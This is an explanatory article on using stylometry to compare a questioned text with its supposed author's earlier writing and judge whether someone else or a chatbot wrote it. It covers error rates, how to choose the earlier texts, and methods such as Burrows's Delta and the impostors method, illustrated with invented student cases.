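# Comparing a text with its author's earlier writing to judge whether a machine wrote it

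## What the comparison asks and what it leaves open

Stylometry measures writing style by counting features such as common words, punctuation and letter sequences. Scholars have applied it to texts of uncertain authorship since the nineteenth century. Now that chatbots can write passable essays and stories, a teacher or editor who suspects that a machine wrote a text can also use stylometry to compare it with the supposed author's earlier writing.

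In an invented case, a history teacher has ten essays that a student, Ines, wrote over two school years. Her sentences are short, she uses many dashes, and she usually misspells "separate". She then hands in an eleventh essay with long, even sentences, no dashes and perfect spelling. The eleventh is the questioned text, the recent text whose origin is in doubt. The ten are her earlier writing, which the teacher accepts as her own work and uses as the standard of comparison. Deciding whether the person who wrote the ten also wrote the eleventh is called authorship verification. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from authorship attribution, where an analyst picks the most likely author from a fixed list of candidates. The teacher has no such list, because if Ines did not write the essay, the author could be a cousin, a stranger on an essay-selling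 website or a chatbot.

### Three questions that people run together

The teacher probably wants to know whether Ines cheated. Three questions of fact come first: whether Ines wrote the eleventh essay, whether a machine wrote it, and how much a machine contributed to it. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, lists these as separate forensic tasks, each with its own methods and weaknesses. Researchers still blur them when naming their work. In 2025, PAN, a series of shared tests for authorship software, ran a task that one entrant's paper, *Unibuc* (2026), calls "Generative AI Detection" in its title and "Generative AI Authorship Verification" in its reference list.

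Authorship verification bears only on whether Ines wrote the essay. If the eleventh essay lies far from the other ten, the result is "different author" whether her cousin wrote it, a website sold it to her, or a chatbot produced it. Ines may even have written it herself, in a way she had not written before. In *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?*, Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier only on students' texts, then tested it on cases where they had replaced another student's text with an answer by the language model GPT-4. When the classifier rejected a GPT-4 answer, it gave the same verdict as it would for a classmate's essay. Concluding that a chatbot wrote the text requires a different kind of evidence.

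A match is just as inconclusive, because a machine can help a good deal without changing the features that stylometry measures. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three language models edit 1,000 human documents under 31 instructions, from fixing grammar to changing tone, and analysed about 273,000 edited versions using 14 features of style. Text that a model had written from scratch had a more varied vocabulary than human writing and higher entropy, meaning that it spread its use of words more evenly. Edited text did not show both increases together, and the 14 features were much worse at telling it from human writing. Shan and colleagues did not compare each edited text with other work by its author, and that comparison might work somewhat better. Still, if a chatbot only corrects Ines's grammar, most of her sentences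 and their measurable features will stay the same.

Help with ideas is harder still to see in the style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) judges a document's prose separately from its ideas, meaning its claims, its events and their order. A person or a machine can supply either part. If a chatbot gives Ines an argument and an outline and she writes every sentence, the word choices and punctuation are hers, so the essay should match her earlier writing. Some AI models can recognise such texts from their content. On stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as a machine's 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. Neither model had the writer's earlier work, and it is not obvious that having it would have helped.

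People disagree on how much machine editing makes a text machine-written. The test collections that Desai and colleagues used label a human text as AI prose once a language model has edited it, however lightly. In the lightest set of edits, the model changed a median of 2% of the words, or about fifteen words in a 750-word essay. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Fifteen corrections to Ines's essay could therefore make it machine prose under the first definition but leave it human prose under the second.

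None of this settles whether she broke a rule. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) treats getting from "this passage resembles machine text" to "this student violated the rules" as a chain of separate inferences, each needing its own evidence. A student may undoubtedly be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help with it, while another may have used a grammar tool that the school allows.

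### Her own standard or everybody's

The usual alternative is an AI detector, a program that scores a text as human or machine-written based on how humans and machines write in general, without knowing the author. Some detectors learn the difference from large collections of both kinds of writing; others use a language model to measure how predictable each word is. Neither kind needs the ten old essays, but neither can tell Ines's writing from her cousin's. Even a perfect detector would pass an essay by the cousin, because a human wrote it.

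A general standard can misjudge people whose ordinary writing resembles a machine's. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native writers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, so actual machine help made the essays look more human. Schnell contrasts this with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for a graduate admissions exam and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Error rates also vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, when ChatGPT could have had little to do with them. Binoculars flagged practically none,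 a trained classifier called RADAR flagged 88%, and a simple test of word predictability flagged every one.

A writer whom such tools flag can use her earlier writing in her defence. If Ines has always written plain, predictable English, her ten old essays share that trait with the eleventh, and comparing them gives no reason to doubt her. Oliveira and colleagues argue that a method that profiles the student instead of the language model should therefore be fairer to non-native speakers and people with unusual styles. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it directly, and one of their results fits it poorly. They report AUC, the chance that a method scores a random same-author case above a random different-author case, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. Their method reached 0.79 and 0.83 on two sets of texts from the University of Melbourne, but 0.68 on essays by Swedish students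 of English. Other methods also do poorly on the Swedish essays, so the lower score may not be due to the students writing in a second language.

The need for this defence has also shrunk, at least in English. In a test by Desai and colleagues, the current Pangram detector flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, flagged one. Both caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Someone who uses a detector this accurate on English prose will seldom accuse an innocent writer. These results cover only English, though, and a teacher may well use one of the weaker tools that Park and colleagues tried.

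The first problem with the personal standard is that it requires old texts, which a new student or a debut novelist may not have. The newest models hardly need them for well-known writers. Desai and colleagues found that these models can often name the author of a single text without being given any samples, because they absorbed that person's published work in training. But Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of none of the 91 stories by writers it did not know, and most school students are also unknown to the models. Someone has to collect the students' earlier writing, and it has to be genuine, because if a chatbot wrote the earlier essays too, a new chatbot essay will match them.

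The comparison also assumes, as Mikros spells out, that each person writes in a distinctive way and that the distinctive features recur steadily enough from text to text to be compared. People sometimes call this a linguistic fingerprint. Kiefer and colleagues think the word is misleading, since a fingerprint stays fixed while style shifts with topic, audience and medium, and over the years. Students are a difficult group because their writing varies over several years of study. Crockett (2023), who has worked on the stylometry of student assignments for a decade, holds that any such method must allow for this variation.

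### From the Federalist Papers to chatbots

In 1851 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested that the average length of an author's words might identify him, an idea that Johnson (2024), in *Stylometry*, calls simplistic and often misleading. The classic success came a century later with the Federalist Papers, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay had published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win New York's support for the new American constitution. Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to the same twelve papers. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, found that average sentence length was useless for telling the two apart, because Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. Function words, the grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but" whose frequency depends little on topic, worked much better. Hamilton used "upon" about three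 times per thousand words, while Madison used it about once in six thousand. In one analysis, Mosteller and Wallace chose and weighted such words using half of the papers of known authorship and checked the result on the other half before turning to the disputed twelve. They attributed all twelve to Madison. Rudman (2012) argues instead that many of the twelve, perhaps all, were joint work, which an analysis designed to choose between two names is poorly suited to detecting.

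In the late 1970s, lawyers for Patty Hearst, a kidnap victim on trial for bank robbery, offered stylometric evidence that the taped statements she had read out were not her own words. According to Johnson, the trial judge and the appeals court both refused it. In the early 1990s, A. Q. Morton promoted the cusum technique, which charts running totals of simple language habits to show whether a text has more than one author. In *A critical examination of assumptions underlying the cusum technique of forensic linguistics*, Sandford, Aked and colleagues tested those assumptions on a variety of materials and found no support for them. By the time of a 1995 review, *Forensic Stylometry*, the dispute had reached British television. Stylistic comparison was more successful in the Unabomber case. Mikros cites twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate" and "presumably", that together linked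 the bomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. In *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019), Stavngaard, Sørensen and colleagues trained and tested a neural network on some 131,000 Danish school essays to find work that students had bought. Language models arrived a few years later, and researchers such as Oliveira and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to them.

### Two ways to be wrong

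A comparison usually produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which a text is judged not to be the supposed author's work. Any threshold can flag an essay the student wrote or pass one the student didn't write. The Danish test gives realistic rates for both errors. Half of its cases paired a student's earlier essays with that student's latest one, and half paired them with a randomly chosen essay by another student. Scaled to 2,000 cases, the published rates give the following counts.

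| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student wrote it | 147 | 853 | 1,000 |
| Somebody else wrote it | 896 | 104 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,043 | 957 | 2,000 |

In this table, the false positive rate is the share of genuine texts that the method flags, which is 14.7% (147 out of 1,000). The catch rate is the share of texts not by the author that the method flags, which is 89.6% (896 out of 1,000). The false accusation share is the share of flagged texts that are genuine, which is 14.1% (147 out of 1,043). The false accusation share is close to the false positive rate here because half the essays were someone else's. It would be far higher in a class where few students cheat.

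The papers use these terms loosely. Stavngaard and colleagues call the 14.1% a "false accusation rate", which is easy to mistake for the false positive rate. Many papers on authorship verification also treat "same author" as the positive result, so they count a wrongly flagged student as a false negative.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When Stavngaard and colleagues tuned their system to reduce false accusations, it flagged fewer genuine essays, down from 147 to about 98 per thousand, but missed more essays written by other people, up from 104 to 175 per thousand.

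## Choosing the author's earlier texts

In the invented case, the history teacher assumed without checking that Ines had written the ten essays in the file herself. If Ines is sixteen in December 2026, she wrote all ten after chatbots had become common, probably at home, and some may not be entirely her own work. Before measuring anything, the teacher should check when Ines wrote each essay, whether she had help, how similar it is in type to the eleventh, and how long it is.

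### Date and proof of authorship

A text written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is very unlikely to contain machine prose, because few students or novelists used language models before then. The text's date also needs evidence. A file's creation date can change when somebody copies the file, but a school platform's upload record, a sent email or a marked paper copy is harder to alter.

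By December 2026, a strict cut-off excludes the last four years of a person's writing. This is a drawback because accuracy falls as the gap between two texts grows, which is also a reason to weight recent texts more heavily. Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent loss of accuracy on texts from 2023 to 2025 on a German fan fiction site, which may mean that most were written without a chatbot. But nobody had recorded which writers used one, and they suspect that the community's dislike of AI kept its use low. The result may not hold for students, who have more reason to use a chatbot. For the years since 2022, the safest texts are those that the author wrote under supervision, such as exam answers.

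Even a reliably dated text may have been written by someone other than its named author. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe how Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists saw that his had a different grammatical function. Anyone who had used all the emails in her name as samples of her earlier writing would have mixed his style with hers. In a school, the other writer is more likely to be a parent or a tutor, and the best evidence that the student wrote the text is a teacher who watched them write it.

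### Contaminated texts

Many texts are only partly their author's work. A novelist's published books have been copy-edited, but her new manuscript has not, so a comparison may pick up the copy-editor's punctuation and make an honest author look suspicious. Her earlier unedited manuscripts are better for comparison, if she has kept them. Students often write in groups. In the software engineering course that supplied one of Oliveira and colleagues' Melbourne collections, six of the ten assessments were team work, and a team report doesn't show any one student's style.

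Copied material is easier to remove. The collections that Zeng and Nini used leave out email signatures, routine greetings, repeated tweets, retweets and accounts run by software, such as weather bots. With essays, the analyst should cut quotations, reference lists and any wording from the assignment sheet, both in the earlier texts and in the questioned one.

Machine-assisted texts do more damage, because they pull the standard towards the style that the comparison is meant to detect. Suppose that Ines wrote seven of the ten essays herself, with 10, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13 and 14 dashes per thousand words. The average is 12, and the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around the average, is 1.3. The eleventh essay has no dashes, which puts it more than nine standard deviations from the average. Now suppose that a chatbot wrote the other three essays, also without dashes. With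 all ten essays in the standard, the average falls to 8.4 and the standard deviation rises to 5.9. The eleventh essay is then only 1.4 standard deviations from the average, so its lack of dashes no longer looks unusual.

If a chatbot wrote most of the ten earlier essays and Ines wrote the eleventh herself, the eleventh would differ from the rest and could be wrongly judged machine-written. The analyst can rarely make a mixed text usable by cutting out the machine's sentences, because editing hides who wrote what, and Mikros notes that current methods do poorly on heavily edited texts. It is usually better to drop the whole text.

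### Genre, topic, audience and language

People write differently for different readers. In one pair of texts from the PAN tests, the same person chats about porridge and pancakes in an interview and confirms appointments in a series of polite emails, and the wording of the two texts has almost nothing in common.

Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues (2022), in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022*, measured how much this matters. They paired essays, emails, business memos and text messages by native English speakers aged 18 to 22. In half of the pairs, both texts had the same author. The best AUC of any program was 0.598, not much better than guessing. Three programs that had done extremely well on fan fiction the year before labelled almost every pair "different author". One of them, built on the same method that Oliveira and colleagues adapted for students, labelled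 only 57 of 10,478 pairs "same author", so it rejected at least 5,182 of the 5,239 genuine ones. A school that used such a program to compare essays with students' earlier emails would accuse nearly every student.

Recordings are no better, so a transcript of Ines explaining her essay cannot stand in for earlier essays. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023* (Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues, 2023) reports a best AUC of 0.616 when the task added interviews and other speech. Even that score was inflated, because the winning team had trained on some of the test pairs.

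A difference in genre matters less when the genres are similar. In *Overview of the Author Identification Task at PAN 2015*, Stamatatos, Daelemans and colleagues (2015) compared essays with reviews by Dutch-language students and, separately, compared Greek opinion articles that differed only in topic. The best AUC was 0.825 on the Dutch texts and 0.887 on the Greek ones. The change of genre may not explain the whole difference, since the Greek texts were about twice as long and each Greek case included more known texts.

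Kiefer and colleagues looked at which features survive a change of genre. For each feature they calculated

stability = 1 − (variation within an author across genres ÷ variation between authors),

so a positive value means that the feature differs more between people than it does within one person's writing. Between reviews and forum posts, 85% of features had positive stability. Between reviews and fictional stories, only 48% did. When they plotted all the features together, the texts grouped mainly by genre and not by author. An essay by Ines might therefore lie closer to a stranger's essay than to her own short stories.

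Software can learn to allow for some differences between genres. A language model that Kiefer and colleagues trained on a mixture of genres did almost as well when comparing a review with a forum post as when comparing two forum posts. But a teacher who downloads a ready-made tool is unlikely to know what it was trained on, so matching the genre is still safer.

A change of topic is less serious, but it can mislead in both directions. One of the most influential features in Oliveira and colleagues' classifier for the Swedish students' essays was the letter sequence "nur", which seems to have come from words such as "nursing" and from an essay about a poem with a nurse in it. A second essay about nurses would look like the same author's work simply because of its topic, and a genuine essay about trade would lack that resemblance. One remedy is to use earlier texts on several topics. Stamatatos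 and colleagues cite an experiment by Sapkota and colleagues in which training on several topics made it considerably easier to recognise an author writing on a new one.

The earlier texts should be in the same language as the text being judged, because the function words and letter sequences of a Polish essay cannot be compared directly with those of an English one. Accuracy figures from one language also don't apply to another. In *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) had programs search a large collection for other texts by the author of a given text. The best program overall placed at least one such text in its top five results for 42% of Chinese texts but only 19% of Russian ones.

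Sometimes no close match exists. Stamatatos and colleagues give the example of a disputed suicide note, since no one would expect to find earlier ones by the same person. The analyst then has to use the nearest genre available and accept a weaker result.

### How many words

Most advice on length goes back to Maciej Eder, who tested Delta, a method that compares how often texts use the most common words. In *Does Size Matter?*, Eder (2010) drew random words from 63 English novels to make samples of 500 to 20,000 words, then checked how often Delta picked the right author. Results were poor below 5,000 words and "simply disastrous" below 3,000. Latin prose needed only about 2,500 words. In a later journal article with the same title, Eder (2015) reports that other methods and features had different success rates but needed about the same minimum length.

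*Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017) later gave a lower figure. Eder took 100 English novels by 33 authors, removed one at a time, and compared samples of it with the other 99. This is closer to the situation in schools, where the questioned essay is short but there may be plenty of earlier writing. Samples of fewer than 2,000 words were enough to attribute many of the novels correctly, including Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, but for a few others no sample was long enough.

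Even 2,000 words may be too few for an essay. Eder again picked the words at random from the whole novel, whereas an essay is one continuous passage. In the 2010 experiment, continuous passages always did worse than random words. However, Eder was choosing among dozens of novelists, and a teacher has a different question about one student.

Other researchers use shorter samples. In *Question on sample size* (2018), a mailing-list exchange between Paul Evans and David Hoover, Hoover wrote that 3,000 words is not a statistical requirement. He reported good results on texts of 500 words or fewer, but agreed that results usually weaken as samples shrink. The Melbourne texts on which Oliveira and colleagues did fairly well averaged only 106 words in one collection and about 1,000 in the other. Texts of a few words are almost useless. One program tested by Huang and colleagues ranked another text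 by the same author among its top five matches for 13.5% of texts of up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and for 54.3% of texts above 500 tokens.

There is probably no sharp minimum, but a single 750-word school essay is short by most of these standards, and the teacher cannot lengthen it. Earlier writing is easier to extend because short texts can be joined. When Eder built 8,192-word samples from pieces of different lengths, every piece length gave usable results. But all the pieces in a sample came from the same book, and a year of short school assignments will be less uniform.

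### Texts held out to show normal variation

Five essays of 1,000 words are more useful than one of 5,000, because they show how much the author's writing varies. With a single earlier text, the analyst can measure how much the questioned text differs from it but can't tell whether that difference is unusual for this author. At PAN 2015, the English cases supplied only one known text each, and English was the second hardest of the four languages.

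To find out, the teacher takes each genuine essay in turn and measures its distance from all the others, as if it were the one in doubt. If she includes the questioned essay in the pile, Ines's case yields eleven distances, all measured in the same way. If Ines wrote all eleven essays under similar conditions, each is equally likely to be the most distant, so the questioned essay will be the most distant by chance one time in eleven, or 9%. A teacher who accused students whenever the questioned essay was the most distant would therefore have a false positive rate of 9%. In general, the rate with *n* earlier texts is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 20% with four texts and falls to 1% only with ninety-nine. Almost no student has ninety-nine usable essays, so this test alone can almost never make a strong case against one.

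Held-out texts can also show that an author is hard to recognise. In Eder's 2017 experiment, the method never assigned Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* to Stevenson, however long the sample. Had the novel been unsigned, a reader might have wrongly concluded that he did not write it. For such cases, Eder proposes drawing 100 samples from the questioned text and checking whether they are all assigned to the same person. The sum of the candidates' squared shares of the samples is 1 when one candidate receives them all and 0.5 when two split them evenly. The samples from *Catriona* were scattered among candidates, which is a reason not to trust the result. The check needs several candidate authors, however, so a teacher with one student has to add other people's writing.

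The calculation for Ines assumed that all eleven texts were written under similar conditions. If the ten earlier texts are exam answers and the eleventh is homework, the eleventh may well be the most distant even though she wrote it herself.

### Writers with nothing from before 2022

For most school students, the only texts that predate ChatGPT will be ones they wrote as children. Somebody who is eighteen in December 2026 was fourteen when ChatGPT appeared, and somebody who is fourteen was ten. Comparing a student's current work with those texts would largely measure how the student's writing has changed with age. Adults who began writing after 2022 have no texts from before ChatGPT.

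The obvious substitute is supervised writing, but it tends to be short and hurried. Oliveira and colleagues gave students twenty minutes for four questions and thirty for another two, so the answers were only about 106 words long. The students had no time for second drafts. Students in an exam hall may also have no spellchecker or sources. An honest student's homework is therefore likely to have better spelling and longer sentences than her exam answers, and these same differences made the teacher suspicious of Ines's eleventh essay.

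The size of this effect is unclear. Students on the Melbourne software course did one task in a supervised classroom, but Oliveira and colleagues did not compare it with the tasks that students did on their own. A school can reduce the mismatch by making the supervised session more like homework. Students could have two hours at a keyboard to answer a question of the usual kind, with a spellchecker and sources but no chatbot. Several sessions a year would add up to a few thousand words. It is better to collect these samples routinely than after an accusation, when the student is nervous and knows what the text is for.

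### A worked selection

Marek, also invented, is a 22-year-old master's student in London. In November 2026 he hands in a 2,000-word history essay in English, and his tutor doubts that he wrote it. His archive holds twelve items.

| | Text | Date | Words | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | History homework, paper copy with the teacher's marks | March 2021 | 1,400 | Keep |
| 2 | History homework, uploaded to the school platform | May 2022 | 1,600 | Keep |
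| 3 | Essay for a Polish Saturday school, in Polish | June 2022 | 1,500 | Drop: language |
| 4 | Thirty blog posts about films | 2021–2022 | 3,600 | Drop: genre |
| 5 | University application, partly rewritten by a teacher | October 2022 | 600 | Drop: edited |
| 6 | History exam essay | May 2024 | 900 | Keep |
| 7 | History essay written at home, no drafts | November 2024 | 2,000 | Drop: no proof |
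| 8 | Report by a group of four | February 2025 | 3,000 | Drop: co-written |
| 9 | History exam essay | May 2025 | 1,000 | Keep |
| 10 | Emails to tutors | 2025–2026 | 1,200 | Drop: genre |
| 11 | History essay written at home, discussed with a tutor over several drafts | March 2026 | 2,000 | Keep for now |
| 12 | History exam essay | May 2026 | 1,000 | Keep |

The six remaining texts contain 7,900 words, somewhat fewer once the tutor has cut the quotations. The tutor leaves out item 7 because a chatbot could have written it, even though it has the right genre and length and is fairly recent. The film posts are certainly Marek's and quite long, so the tutor might go back to them if there were too few essays.

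Item 11 is a harder choice. Nobody watched Marek write it, but he talked a tutor through several drafts, which is good evidence that he did. The tutor should run the comparison with and without item 11 and treat the result as unsettled if it changes.

The tutor then holds out each of the six texts in turn. Even if Marek wrote the questioned essay under similar conditions, it has a one in seven chance of being the most distant text. But three of the six are exam answers, so the conditions differed. Items 1, 2 and 11 are the most informative because he wrote them at home. If they are as far from the exam answers as the questioned essay is, its distance gives the tutor no reason to think someone else wrote it.

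## Measuring how far a text lies from the earlier writing

To hold out each text in turn, Marek's tutor needs to measure the distance between one text and a set of others. Some methods count a few common words, which a patient teacher could do by hand. Others need a neural network trained on millions of texts. These complicated methods are often more accurate, but most of them make it harder for the tutor to give a reason that a student or an exam board could check.

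### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows introduced Delta in 2002. The analyst picks the most frequent words in a collection of texts, usually between 50 and 500 of them according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles?* (2026), and works out each text's rate for each word. She also needs reference writers, other people whose texts show how much style normally differs between authors. Their texts give her a mean and a standard deviation for each word. A text's z-score for a word is its rate minus the reference mean, divided by the reference standard deviation. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts, ignoring plus and minus signs:

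Delta = (|z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + … + |zₙ − zₙ′|) ÷ n,

where n is the number of words on the list.

Suppose Ines's teacher uses only three words and takes Ines's classmates as the reference writers. The teacher sets aside one of Ines's ten earlier essays as a check and averages the other nine.

| Rate per 1,000 words | "the" | "of" | "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classmates' mean | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Classmates' standard deviation | 8 | 5 | 1.5 |
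| Ines's nine earlier essays | 52 | 26 | 8 |
| The eleventh essay | 64 | 33 | 5 |
| The essay set aside | 54 | 27 | 7.1 |

For "the", the nine essays have a z-score of (52 − 60) ÷ 8 = −1 and the eleventh has (64 − 60) ÷ 8 = 0.5, a gap of 1.5. The gaps for "of" and "but" are 1.4 and 2, so Delta is (1.5 + 1.4 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 1.63. For the essay set aside, the gaps are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.6, and Delta is 0.35. The eleventh essay is therefore more than four times as far from the nine as the essay set aside, which the teacher accepts as Ines's. The teacher should repeat the check, setting aside each of the other nine in turn.

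The choice of reference writers affects the result. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) shows that the reference means cancel out, because subtracting 60 from both rates for "the" leaves the gap between them unchanged. The standard deviations don't cancel, so if the classmates varied twice as much in their use of "but", its gap would halve and Delta would fall to 1.3 with no change to Ines's essays. A teacher who takes the reference essays from a class that writes very uniformly will get larger distances for everyone.

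The means do affect Cosine Delta, a variant that compares the pattern of a writer's deviations from the average and ignores their size. Scores run from 0 for the same pattern to 2 for the opposite one. The essay set aside scores almost exactly 0, because it has less "the", less "of" and more "but" than the class average, in nearly the same proportions as the other nine. The eleventh essay scores about 1.53. Pronin and Kazartsev also propose a version that compares the rank order of words instead of their rates. On literary texts in four languages, it was about as accurate as Cosine Delta.

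Short texts make all of these versions unreliable. In a 750-word essay, one extra "but" raises the rate by 1.33 per thousand and can move the three-word Delta by about 0.3, almost the whole distance of the essay set aside. With a list of 150 words, each word matters less, but many of them will occur only once or not at all in such an essay. Subject matter can also affect the distance, because an essay about a family holiday will contain more of "I" and "we" than one about the Corn Laws. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) therefore removes pronouns from the list, along with words that occur in too few of the texts.

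Burrows designed Delta to rank candidate authors, with the lowest value indicating the most likely author. The study of Luke converts these values into probabilities that add up to 100% across the candidates, so if Ines were the only candidate, she would get 100% whatever she handed in. Stavngaard and colleagues adapted Delta to the school problem by adding three other students as rivals and accepting an essay as genuine only if the student's earlier work was the closest. With a list of 150 words, this method was right in 67.7% of cases, compared with 87.5% for their neural network. The published rates imply that it rejected about 45% of the genuine essays, which is far too many for a school to act on its results.

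A Delta distance can be broken down word by word, as Pronin and Kazartsev do. In this example, "but" contributes 2 of the 4.9 points. The teacher can tell Ines that her earlier essays use "but" eight times per thousand words and this one only five, and Ines can check the counts herself. With a realistic word list, however, the distance usually consists of many small gaps, none of which would persuade anyone on its own.

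### N-gram tracing

While Delta counts how often a writer uses common words, n-gram tracing looks for longer strings and records only whether they occur. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive items, and a character n-gram is a sequence of n letters, spaces or punctuation marks. *Delta vs. N-Gram Tracing* (Proisl, Evert and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as one from forensic linguistics for very short texts. Linguists first used it on the Bixby Letter, a 139-word letter bearing Abraham Lincoln's signature, and concluded that his secretary John Hay had written it.

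In Zeng and Nini's version, the analyst lists every distinct nine-character string in the questioned text and in the earlier writing. She then counts the strings that appear on both lists and divides by the length of the shorter list. This ratio is called the Simpson coefficient. If the eleventh essay has 4,000 distinct strings and 1,000 of them also occur in Ines's earlier essays, the overlap is 25%. To interpret that figure, the teacher needs the overlap for a genuine essay of the same length and for some classmates' essays.

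A single habit can count several times. The phrase "on the other hand" has 17 characters and so contains nine strings of nine characters, all of which match if both texts contain it. This gives weight to habitual phrases, but equally to a phrase that both texts took from an assignment sheet. Ten earlier essays offer more chances of a match than three, so the analyst should compare Ines and her classmates on equal amounts of earlier writing.

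Specialists disagree about how best to score the overlap. Zeng and Nini chose the Simpson coefficient because earlier tests with nine-character strings had favoured it. But according to the documentation of *ngram_tracing*, a function in a software package for authorship analysis, other coefficients usually did better in Nini's tests. One is the Phi coefficient, which also counts strings missing from both texts. An analyst should choose a coefficient before looking at the questioned text, since trying several and keeping the most damning result would make a false accusation more likely.

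The same function can list the strings that appear in two texts and nowhere else in the collection. When the texts match, this list is good evidence to show people, because anyone can see that both contain the same unusual phrase. A mismatch is harder to demonstrate, because the teacher could only show Ines a list of phrases that the eleventh essay lacks, and any short essay lacks most of its author's favourite phrases.

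### The impostors method

The impostors method, which Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter published in 2014, tests whether a questioned text is closer to the author's earlier writing than to texts by other people. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of the most successful methods of the following decade. The analyst collects texts by "impostors", other people who could plausibly have written the questioned text. A program picks a random subset of the features, typically frequent four-character strings, and checks whether the author's earlier writing or an impostor's text is closest to the questioned text. It repeats this many times with different random subsets, and the score is the share of rounds in which the author's earlier writing is closest.

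If Ines's earlier essays are the closest to the eleventh in 31 of 100 rounds, the score is 0.31. A genuine essay might score 0.88. The random picks matter because a chance resemblance often depends on a few features and disappears in rounds that leave them out. The true author's writing should stay close whichever features remain. Zeng and Nini used a later version that takes the author's rank among the impostors in each round instead of counting only first places. They ran it for 25 rounds with 300 features and 100 impostors, favouring impostors whose writing was already similar to the author's.

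Koppel and Winter found that the method could work on texts of only 500 words. It needed fewer impostor texts when they were in the same genre as the author's, though about 200 texts from web searches could make up for a poor match. In later tests by Oren Halvani, a genre mismatch lowered accuracy much more. Accuracy was 0.92 when chat logs were used as impostors for other chat logs. It fell to 0.74 with blogs as impostors and to 0.54, barely better than chance, with business emails or academic articles.

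A mismatch can cause either kind of error. If the impostors are emails, almost any history essay will be closer to Ines's essays than to the emails, so a chatbot's essay may pass as hers. If her earlier texts are exam answers but the impostors are her classmates' homework, her own homework may resemble theirs more than it resembles her exams, and the method would then wrongly flag it.

The result is easy to state: "in 69 rounds out of 100, somebody else's writing was closer than yours." However, the program can't clearly show in what way the other writing was closer. Nini and colleagues give the example of the string "f th", which occurs in "of the" and "if that" but also in "grief therapy". A frequent "f th" might therefore reflect either a grammatical habit or the subject of the essay. The random picks also make the score vary slightly from run to run, so the analyst should report the average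 of several runs.

### Feature vector difference

Delta gives a gap of one standard deviation the same weight for every word, although some habits distinguish people much better than others. The feature vector difference method uses examples to determine which gaps matter. Weerasinghe and Greenstadt entered it in the 2020 PAN tests, where it came second, and Oliveira and colleagues adapted it for students.

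The program first turns each text into a long list of numbers. Oliveira and colleagues included letter sequences, punctuation, 179 function words, word lengths, the variety of the vocabulary and sequences of parts of speech, such as a preposition followed by an article and a noun. The program subtracts one text's list from the other's and drops the minus signs. It does this for many training pairs whose authorship is known, and a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, learns a weight for each difference. For a new pair with differences d₁, d₂ and so on, it calculates

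P(same author) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)),

where b is a constant and each w is a learned weight, usually negative, since larger differences make a single author less likely.

The three gaps from the Delta example can serve as the differences. Suppose training gave a constant of 2 and weights of −0.5 for "the", −0.3 for "of" and −1.2 for "but". The sum for the eleventh essay is then 2 − 0.75 − 0.42 − 2.4 = −1.57, and the formula gives 17%. For the essay set aside, the sum is about 1.1 and the result is 75%. The 17% depends on how many of the training pairs had a single author, which was half of them in Oliveira and colleagues' data, so it is not the chance that Ines wrote the essay.

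The method's weak point is its training. For the Melbourne software course, Oliveira and colleagues had only 18 training cases, far fewer than the number of features, so some of the weights may reflect chance patterns in those few students' texts. Accuracy also varies widely with the kind of text. When Nini and colleagues ran the method on twelve collections of English texts, it was right 93.9% of the time on posts from a question-and-answer site but only 53.3% on travel reviews.

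The high figure may overstate how well the method works. In the question-and-answer collection, the two texts in each same-author pair came from forums on different subjects, while both texts in each different-author pair came from one forum. A classifier could score well there by learning that a change of subject means the same author, a rule that would be useless in a school. Nini and colleagues hid most topic words from the classifier, but some traces of the subject may have remained.

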